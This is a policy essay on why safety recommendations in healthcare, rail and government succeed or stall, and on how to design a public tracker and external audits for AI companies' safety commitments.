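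Real decisions show a similar pattern. Researchers in the Netherlands compared 12,880 decisions by 61 general practitioners with 47 recommendations from national guidelines. The doctors followed clear recommendations in 67% of decisions and vague ones in 36%. They followed uncontroversial recommendations in 68% of decisions and controversial ones in 35%. Both ambiguity and conflict, the two parts of Matland's model, therefore seem to matter. The study was observational, so the vague recommendations may have had other faults too.

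Specific wording makes clear what people have to do and lets outsiders check whether they have done it. In Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework by a known date, and most did. They also promised to stop work on dangerous models, but that promise depended on thresholds each company set for itself, and several companies weakened it. Positive train control is a strong counterexample. The NTSB clearly described what it wanted, but implementation still took fifty years, mainly because of cost.

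Wording can also be too narrow. Parenting Research Centre's *Implementation of recommendations arising from previous inquiries* (2015), written for an Australian royal commission on child sexual abuse, surveyed 44 public servants and interviewed 43 other people involved in such reforms. It concluded that prescriptive recommendations can miss the real cause of a problem and encourage compliance for its own sake. The best wording probably specifies the result and the proof required but leaves the method open.

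Outsiders also need to be able to read the text. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting advanced models before their release. The public cannot use an unpublished framework to check implementation, however precise it is.

### A legal duty and an owner with authority

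A legal duty can make inaction more expensive than action, or override an organization's reason for refusing. The best evidence again comes from positive train control. The NTSB had recommended it for 38 years before Congress required it in 2008, and the railways then installed it. The remedy and the body recommending it had not changed, so the law was probably the main reason they did, although the Chatsworth collision had also made the remedy harder to oppose.

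The AI in Government Act is evidence against relying on law alone. No agency appears to have faced consequences for missing one of the Act's deadlines, whereas a railway that missed its deadline risked having to suspend services. However, companies may promise less when a promise is enforceable, as OpenAI's narrower framework for regulators suggests.

An owner needs to know that the task is theirs and have the means to do it. Trump's 2019 order failed on the first point because some agencies did not know whether it applied to them. George Tenet's order for officers to serve in other agencies failed on the second because he controlled staff and money only at the CIA. But authority does not by itself give anyone a reason to act, and the CIA also took no action on most of the recommendations it could have carried out alone.

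Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, concluded that recommendations are more likely to be implemented when they are close to the manager responsible. They interviewed managers at a Swedish university hospital about 254 recommendations from 50 incident investigations. The hospital had acted on 82 of the 175 recommendations (47%) that one department could carry out by itself, 30 of the 72 (42%) that needed another part of the hospital, and one of the seven that needed someone outside it. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because the first two rates are similar and the third is based on only seven recommendations.

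Their evidence on staff turnover is more convincing. A new chief medical officer paid attention to only three of 29 investigations begun under the previous one, and new department heads did so in only six of 41 cases. The same thing happened after Lakanal House, when four junior ministers in turn inherited the coroner's letter. Giving each new manager a list of unfinished recommendations would be an easy remedy.

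Owners may also be less likely to implement a recommendation when they need someone else's consent. The Parenting Research Centre checked 288 recommendations from 67 Australian inquiries and found that governments had fully implemented 39% of those about legislation, compared with 52% of those about systems. The need for a parliament's agreement may explain the gap, consistent with Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic, but new laws also take longer, and some of the inquiries were recent.

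### Trackers, deadlines, pressure and replies

A permanent tracker keeps a task from being forgotten when managers leave and makes someone responsible for following up. The Swedish hospital had no proper system for recording what it had done about recommendations, and its managers could not say what had happened to 22% of them. Poor follow-up may be common, since the vast majority of health staff surveyed for *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* disagreed that recommendations were reliably implemented. The NTSB and GAO do have such systems, and their high implementation rates are the best evidence for trackers. But the slow response to the GAO's priority letters shows that recommendations can stall even with persistent follow-up.

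A deadline sets a date after which inaction counts as failure. Far more agencies posted the required documents under Biden's AI order than under Trump's 2019 order, but the deadlines were only one of several differences, so it is unknown how much they contributed. A deadline does little if the body responsible for the work can change it without anyone objecting. The British housing department set its own date for new fire guidance and then moved it repeatedly.

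Pressure works mainly through embarrassment. Eight American agencies published an AI inventory or an explanation within months of the Stanford researchers reporting that they had published neither. That task was easy and entirely within the agencies' control. The MPs who kept writing about fire safety wanted something harder, and the official they needed to overrule was drafting the replies to their letters.

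Since November 2009, the Australian state of Victoria has required most public bodies that receive a coroner's recommendation to reply in writing within three months, and the court publishes the reply. *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?* (Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) surveyed recipients about 164 recommendations. They had accepted 37%, rejected 27%, and already taken the recommended action for other reasons in the remaining 36%. For about half the accepted recommendations, recipients said an important reason for accepting was knowing that the reply was compulsory and would appear online.

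However, an earlier survey by Watterson and colleagues, published before the duty to reply existed, found that organisations in Victoria accepted 39% of recommendations at least in part. The two surveys counted acceptance differently, so comparing them cannot settle whether the duty raised the acceptance rate, but they give no sign that it did. A body that has to reply can still send a vague promise, as Eric Pickles did after Lakanal House. The duty may be more useful for making those who refuse a recommendation say so openly.

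### Strong and weak corrective actions

These conditions affect whether a body acts, but the action may still do little good. Hospital safety researchers therefore rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people's memory and attention. Redesigned equipment can make a mistake physically impossible, while training helps only if staff remember it when they are busy.

*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies of hospitals' investigations of their own incidents and extracted 4,579 recommendations. Of these, 3,262 could be placed in a ranking developed by the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

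| Strength | Examples | Share of the 3,262 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Changes to buildings, standard equipment, devices that block an error | 7% |
| Medium | Checklists, audits, better software, more staff | 28% |
| Weak | Training, new written procedures, warnings | 65% |

Another 656 recommendations were too vague to classify, including 280 that amounted to "provide counseling". Training alone made up 27% of the full 4,579.

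Investigators often choose weak actions because they stop at what an individual did wrong. *Our first review* found that when Hong Kong hospitals identified staff behaviour as a cause, they usually recommended discussing the incident at a meeting or retraining the people involved. Lea and colleagues suggested that hospitals also prefer changes they can make themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation, because *From safety science to operational reality* examined 22 reports by England's national patient safety investigator and found that their recommendations clustered at the weakest level too.

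A high implementation rate can hide weak remedies. One American children's hospital carried out 95% of the 78 actions it planned after 20 serious incidents, but only 10% of the planned actions were strong. In Victoria, 36 of the 60 recommendations that organisations accepted led to training or education, and only five led to changes in equipment or products. Even weak actions such as training can be hard to implement. In the Parenting Research Centre's audit, Australian governments had failed to implement 10 of 17 recommendations on child-protection training.

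The best evidence for redesign comes from American veterans' hospitals, which used a checklist to find and remove hazards on psychiatric wards, including points from which a patient could hang. *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (2016) found that the suicide rate fell from 4.2 per 100,000 admissions before the programme to 0.74 after it began. VA Research Currents reported no suicides in the last three years studied. The comparison had no control group, and suicides on wards are rare, so other improvements may explain some of the fall. But the reduction lasted for years, as one would expect from changes to the building. Australia's royal commission on deaths in custody had asked for the same kind of change in prison cells.

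Researchers have hardly tested the ranking as a whole. None of the 11 studies in the review by Lea and colleagues fully reported whether similar incidents happened again. A redesign can also introduce new dangers, and training may be the right answer when staff lack a skill.

Many AI commitments would fall in the lower two rows of the hospital table, since publishing a policy, forming a team and hiring an auditor all depend on people acting well later. Software that prevents a risky test from starting unless monitoring is on would be a stronger measure. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

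### Limits of the comparison

The nine cases are not a random sample. Several are well documented because a disaster led to an inquiry with access to internal papers, so the table probably includes too many failures. The recommendations that were implemented may also have been easier to carry out. Victoria carried out most of its bushfire plan under an independent monitor, but ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, points out that many of the recommendations asked for improvements to existing policies. The monitor may therefore have had less effect than the results suggest.

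The conditions also tend to occur together. A government that wants a reform is likely to give it money, a deadline and a senior official, even if the reform might have succeeded with only one of them. Eleven rows are too few to separate the effects of seven overlapping conditions. The trial with invented patients is the only experiment here that tests whether a condition changes what people do.

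Definitions can change the implementation rate considerably. Parenting Research Centre rated 48% of its recommendations fully implemented, 16% partly implemented, 21% not implemented and 14% impossible to determine. Adding the partial cases and leaving out the undetermined ones would raise the rate to 75%. The Victorian survey gives an even wider range. It counts nine recommendations as accepted even though the organisation was still deciding what to do about them. Excluding those nine gives a rate of 31%, while including everything the organisations had already done for other reasons gives 73%.

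### Reasoned refusals and neglect

An implementation rate of 100% would be a bad goal because some recommendations are wrong. The panels on US intelligence disagreed about human spying, for example, so nobody could have followed them all. Victoria's coroners sent recommendations to 13 organisations by mistake. They also issued recommendations almost three years after a death on average, which helps explain why organisations had so often already acted.

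Cost can also be a good reason to refuse, as it could have been for positive train control. For the 45 recommendations that organisations in Victoria rejected, the important reasons they gave most often were that the action was impractical (18) or irrelevant to their work (16). An organisation that doesn't want to act could give the same reasons.

One way to tell a refusal from neglect is to check when the stated reason first applied. In 2002 a review recommended that South Australia consider a card-based system for screening people who work with children. The state later told the royal commission on child sexual abuse that online databases had replaced such systems. That was a good reason not to introduce cards in 2013, but the state did not explain why it had done nothing in the years after the review. For another recommendation, it could find no record of a decision to refuse. Lost files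 may account for some gaps like this, but without a record it is hard to tell whether anyone made a decision.

The reason for an objection should also address the problem behind the recommendation. Western Australia objected to group programmes for young sex offenders because taking part could reveal their identities, a specific harm that others could weigh against the benefits. Its objections to a proposed taskforce on why people withdraw complaints of sexual assault were less persuasive. Its advisers said there was no evidence of how often this happened, but the taskforce would have gathered that evidence. Their better argument was that the taskforce would repeat the work of the inquiry that proposed it.

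A reasoned refusal therefore needs a date, a named decision-maker and a reason others can check. If the danger is real, the body should also state what it will do instead or why it accepts the risk. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause meets most of this standard, because the company published its argument and critics could answer it. Google DeepMind loosened its framework's wording without a clear justification, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had a good reason.

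## How to build a credible tracker of AI commitments

A tracker is a public record of each commitment's exact wording and status, and the evidence for that status. Much of the work is clerical. The hard parts are deciding what counts as finished and getting evidence that companies do not publish.

### Setting up an entry

The tracker's editors should save the exact text of each commitment on the day it appears and put a copy in an outside archive. When Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments of 2023, they found that companies often removed documents from their websites or buried them several layers deep. If a company revises a commitment, the editors should keep both versions, mark what changed and record the company's reason, if it gave one.

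Next, editors should split the text into parts that each have a yes-or-no answer. A promise to test every new model before release and publish the results has three: whether the company tested every model, whether it finished before release, and whether it published the results. But splitting can distort an average. Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into between two and seven parts each and averaged across all 30 parts, so the commitment on public reporting counted three and a half times as much as the one on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Editors can avoid this by giving a result for each whole promise as well as for each part.

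Every part of a commitment needs an owner and a date. A joint promise should have a separate line for each signatory wherever its wording allows. If the company gave no date, the editors can choose one for their first check, but they should label it as their own so that readers don't mistake it for the company's deadline.

Before the deadline, the editors should also publish what evidence would show that the company kept its promise. Wang and colleagues worked out some of their criteria during scoring, as disagreements came up. That was reasonable in a first study of vague promises, but editors who did it routinely would risk being accused of fitting the criteria to the company. If they publish the criteria early, the company can object before anyone knows the result.

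A tracker should record status and strength of evidence in separate columns. The status can be not yet due, in progress, complete, missed, withdrawn or impossible to tell. A good plan counts only as "in progress", as it does under the NTSB's codes. The evidence can be nothing, the company's own statement, a document outsiders can read, or an independent audit. Readers can then see, for example, that a company has completed nine promises but outsiders have confirmed only two. Deloitte's single column of ratings hid this difference when the ratings relied on governments' old self-reports.

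The editors should send each rating to the company before publishing it, allow perhaps two weeks for a reply, and print the reply beside the rating. The company can correct facts but cannot veto the result. The editors should correct their own mistakes with a dated note and leave the old rating visible, because they criticise companies for quietly rewriting their records.

### A full entry: hiring an external auditor

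The six companies in the White House accord have until the end of December 2026 to hire an external auditor. The entry below is for OpenAI, which had already named some outside assessors. The wording comes from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord*, and the summary of the earlier text comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

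| Field | Entry in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exact text | "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026" |
| Source | White House statement, December 3, 2026 |
| Earlier text | Accord of September 29, 2026: an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the company's controls are working. No date |
| Owner | OpenAI (no executive named) |
| Parts to check | Has OpenAI hired an outside organisation? Did it do so by the deadline? Is the organisation independent? Does its job include monitoring model safety? |
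| Evidence needed | The auditor's name and the signing date, confirmed by both parties, with a published scope and a list of other ties between them |
| Status | Not yet due |
| Evidence so far | OpenAI's announcement of November 16 naming four outside assessors |
| Company's reply | To be requested before the first rating |
| Next check | January 4, 2027 |

The earlier text matters because the auditor's job seems to have changed. In September the auditor was to assess the company's controls, but in December it was to monitor model safety. The word "evaluator" is also missing from the December text. This may just be loose drafting in a short statement, but the wording affects whether OpenAI has already kept the promise.

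OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These four research organisations fit the term "evaluator", but it is less clear that a pilot programme with them amounts to hiring "an external auditor". An auditor normally checks a company against a set standard, and the accord's minimum standards are not due until January. The editors should ask the White House task force whether it accepts the pilot as hiring an auditor, and publish the answer.

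Companies could offer several kinds of evidence that they had hired an auditor, and these differ a lot in what they prove.

| Evidence | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | The company says it has hired an auditor | Who the auditor is, and whether there is a signed contract |
| Contract naming the auditor | The company hired this auditor on this date | What the auditor will examine, if the company keeps the terms private |
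| Published scope | Which models, records and controls the auditor is supposed to examine | Whether the auditor gets that access and does the work |
| Audit report | The auditor did the work and reached these conclusions | Whether the company fixed the problems, and whether anyone is safer as a result |

The promise covers only hiring an auditor, so the audit itself needs a separate entry with no deadline. If the editors used one entry for both, they might mark the external audit complete in January, before it had begun.

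The tracker also needs an entry for a stronger promise from OpenAI. On September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman pledged to bring in outside evaluators with the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the November programme fell far short of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and thought the programme plausibly satisfied the accord but did not fulfil Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI had linked the programme to the accord without mentioning the pledge.

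A tracker that covered only the accord could record a success here and miss the stronger promise. Altman's pledge should stay "in progress", because the programme is a pilot and OpenAI may still widen access. The case is also a good reason to archive executives' promises in interviews and on social media, as well as those in companies' formal documents.

### Why withdrawn promises stay in the total

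Suppose a company has made ten commitments, all now past their deadlines. It has completed four, failed to finish three and withdrawn three. If $c$ is the number completed, $n$ the number made and $w$ the number withdrawn, the completion rate is

$$\frac{c}{n} = \frac{4}{10} = 40\%$$

with the withdrawn promises included, and

$$\frac{c}{n-w} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

without them. If the company then withdraws the three it failed to finish, the second rate jumps to 4/4, or 100%, although the company has done no more work. The first rate stays at 40%. Companies that quietly dropped their 2020 climate targets raised the apparent success rate in the same way.

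Keeping withdrawn promises in the total is a little unfair to a company that had a good reason to withdraw one. To address this, the editors can publish the reasons and count withdrawals separately: "four of ten complete, three unfinished, three withdrawn, two of them with a published reason". If a company replaces an old promise with a better one, the editors should link the two entries and add the new one to the total when it falls due. They should leave promises that are not yet due out of the completion rate, because otherwise a company's rate would drop every time it promised something new.

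The strength of the evidence can change the completion rate as much as the withdrawals do. If auditors have confirmed only two of the four completed promises, the independently confirmed rate is 20%. The tracker should show both rates wherever it gives a headline number.

### A working model for governments' promises

The Open Government Partnership has run something close to this system for more than a decade. Eight governments founded it in 2011, and dozens more have joined. Each member government works with civil society groups to write a voluntary action plan, which lists promises to be more open, for example by publishing contracts or the names of company owners. Researchers from the partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism then check what each government did.

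Reviewers rate each promise twice. When the plan comes out, they ask whether the text is specific enough to verify, whether the promise concerns openness, and how much it could achieve if the government carried it out. At the end of the plan, they rate completion as not started, limited, substantial or complete, or use a separate code if they find no evidence. They also judge whether the promise changed how open the government is. The government and civil society groups can comment on the draft assessment.

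Governments have substantially or fully completed well over half of the promises that reviewers have assessed, but the reviewers judged that only about one in five made government significantly more open. The gap exists partly because governments choose their own promises and can pick easy ones, and partly because the completion figure combines the top two ratings.

An AI tracker could copy the early rating of each promise almost unchanged. Readers would then know from the start that a promise to "advance AI safety research" was too vague to verify, instead of waiting two years for an inconclusive result. The partnership's weaknesses would carry over too. A government with a low completion rate faces little more than an unflattering report, and member governments help fund the reviews. The reviewers also have an easier job than an AI tracker would, because many of the governments' promises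 are to publish something, which anyone can check.

### Checking what companies do not publish

Outsiders cannot tell from public documents whether a company guards its models properly or runs all the tests it describes, so somebody has to look at internal records. In 2025, researchers led by Aidan Homewood of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed compliance reviews, in which an outside organisation checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. Checking this is a narrower task than judging whether the framework is any good, so a reviewer can do it without first settling how dangerous the models are. However, a company with a loose framework could pass easily while a safer company fails because its framework is stricter.

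The researchers also acknowledged that reviewers could leak secrets, that the work takes staff time, and that a bad result could damage the company's reputation. They suggested several versions of the review, from minimal to comprehensive, so that a company could start small.

In January 2026, AVERI, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed broader audits that would verify a company's safety claims and also judge its practices against outside standards. It described four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors have limited time and access and must take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, which governments might require to verify a treaty. The scale is the most useful part of the proposal for a tracker, because "audited" can describe anything from a few interviews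 to months of unrestricted access.

Auditors can give the public useful information while keeping most of what they see confidential. For example, an auditor who examines how a company protects its model weights could publish that the company has implemented nine of the twelve protections it promised, without identifying the missing three. A tracker entry based on such an audit should name the auditor and who paid for the audit, list the kinds of records the auditor saw, and note any the company refused to show. It should also say whether the company could edit the findings.

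Support for giving outsiders this kind of access was growing in September 2026. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted evaluators inside AI companies to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", which is the kind of checking a tracker needs. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require the leading developers to bring in outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that evaluators alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She also wanted common standards of measurement, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems. A tracker could help inform outsiders by giving every failed check a public entry that stays open until the company has dealt with it.

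### Insiders and the dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on employees who know which records exist and which questions to ask. In early October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

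The three researchers gave their side in a public letter on October 8 and in separate posts. Korbak reported being told, though not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls over ‘abrupt’ firing of OpenAI safety team members*). Jasmine Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email, but that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

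OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told *Fortune* there had been a pattern of misconduct, and said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not disclose what information the three researchers had mishandled or which rules they had broken.

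Outsiders cannot tell which account is right from what either side has published. Both could be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief an auditor could break a confidentiality rule while doing it, especially if the rule was unclear. Either way, Korbak's description of a security guard taking the badge of METR's main contact gives other employees a reason to tell the next auditor less.

The letter expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it named METR as one of its four assessors. It is less clear whether access has narrowed, though NPR described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

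A written agreement before each audit would reduce the risk of such disputes. It should state what employees may share with the auditor, through which channel, and who decides unclear cases. OpenAI's November announcement has sections on employee discussions, dispute resolution and conflicts of interest, so the company has at least recognised the problem.

California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain safety employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The list doesn't include nonprofit auditors or trackers, so the editors should tell a worried employee to see a lawyer before sending the tracker anything. They can use any tip they receive to ask the company a precise question and look for a second source, without publishing anything that would identify the sender.

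### Who could run it

| Host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Can start at once and rate companies and governments alike | No right to see internal records, and no guaranteed income |
| Industry standards body | Technical staff, and possibly access to unreleased models | The companies it rates would probably fund it and help govern it |
| Parliament | Permanent, and can summon ministers and executives | Party loyalties, and little technical expertise |
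| Government institute | Technical staff who can also handle classified information | Ministers control its leaders, its budget and often what it publishes |

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, Rubio-Licht reported, citing CNN. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US stockbrokers. That authority is private, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body without such legal backing would be closer to Responsible Care. Testing models also wouldn't establish whether developers keep their commitments, because a model could pass every test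 even if its developer had dropped half of them.

Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, so a tracker should treat their findings as claims to check.

A government institute could be a natural host because it can employ specialists and keep secrets, but its independence can be fragile, as the American example shows. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. In November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Burke, 2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.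 A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in *The Information* that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House.

CAISSI was already weak. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned within months, leaving the center without a permanent leader. It had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. Burke notes that some people think being closer to the president under the new arrangement could bring the center more prominence and money.

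That may be true of its testing work, but that would not make CAISSI a credible judge of the accord. The White House negotiated the accord and set the deadlines, so it has an interest in announcing that the companies met them. Officials who reported to the White House would be rating their superiors' agreement.

Parliaments are better suited to checking governments' promises than companies'. A committee can require a minister to explain a missed date, and an audit office such as the GAO can see departments' records. Neither usually has the same power over a private company. The best arrangement is probably for a nonprofit to keep the record, auditors to supply evidence it cannot get, and legislators to question companies and ministers about unresolved entries. If the nonprofit ran out of money, another organisation could take over the record, provided the nonprofit had published all its data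 and rules.

### Gaming, cost, secrecy and funding

Companies could raise their scores by making many easy promises. Before any deadlines pass, a panel should therefore mark the few commitments that matter most to safety, and the tracker should show those results individually. A company could also protect its score by promising nothing, so the tracker should include companies with no commitments and leave their entries blank. Otherwise, readers might mistake a lack of commitments for a good record. Editors also have an incentive to rate harshly, since harsh ratings attract more press coverage. Bias would be easier to spot if two people scored each entry separately and the tracker published how often they disagreed.

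A tracker based on public documents is fairly cheap. Wang and colleagues had two people determine each of their 480 scores. If each person spent an hour per score, that would come to 960 hours, or 24 weeks of full-time work for one person. Later rounds should take less time because only new, changed or overdue entries need attention. A language model can also help find extra documents, as it did for Wang and colleagues, who then read the sources themselves. A tracker that does the same should not rely on a model made by a company it rates. Audits cost far more because they need specialists, secure premises and months of access.

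Some secrecy is justified, for example about how to steal a model or make a weapon. But governments and companies can withhold the text that a tracker needs, as the White House has done with its framework for vetting advanced models. Advocacy groups argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that members of Congress needed full access to the framework while writing AI laws. Until the White House publishes it, a tracker should list the framework as "text withheld" rather than leave it out, and should not accept any claim that a company complies with it.

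The problem of companies paying their own reviewers has a tested remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor instead. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then cut their pollution.

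The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, and measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI company's safeguards. But instead of each hiring its own auditors, as they do under the accord, AI companies could adopt the same arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors.
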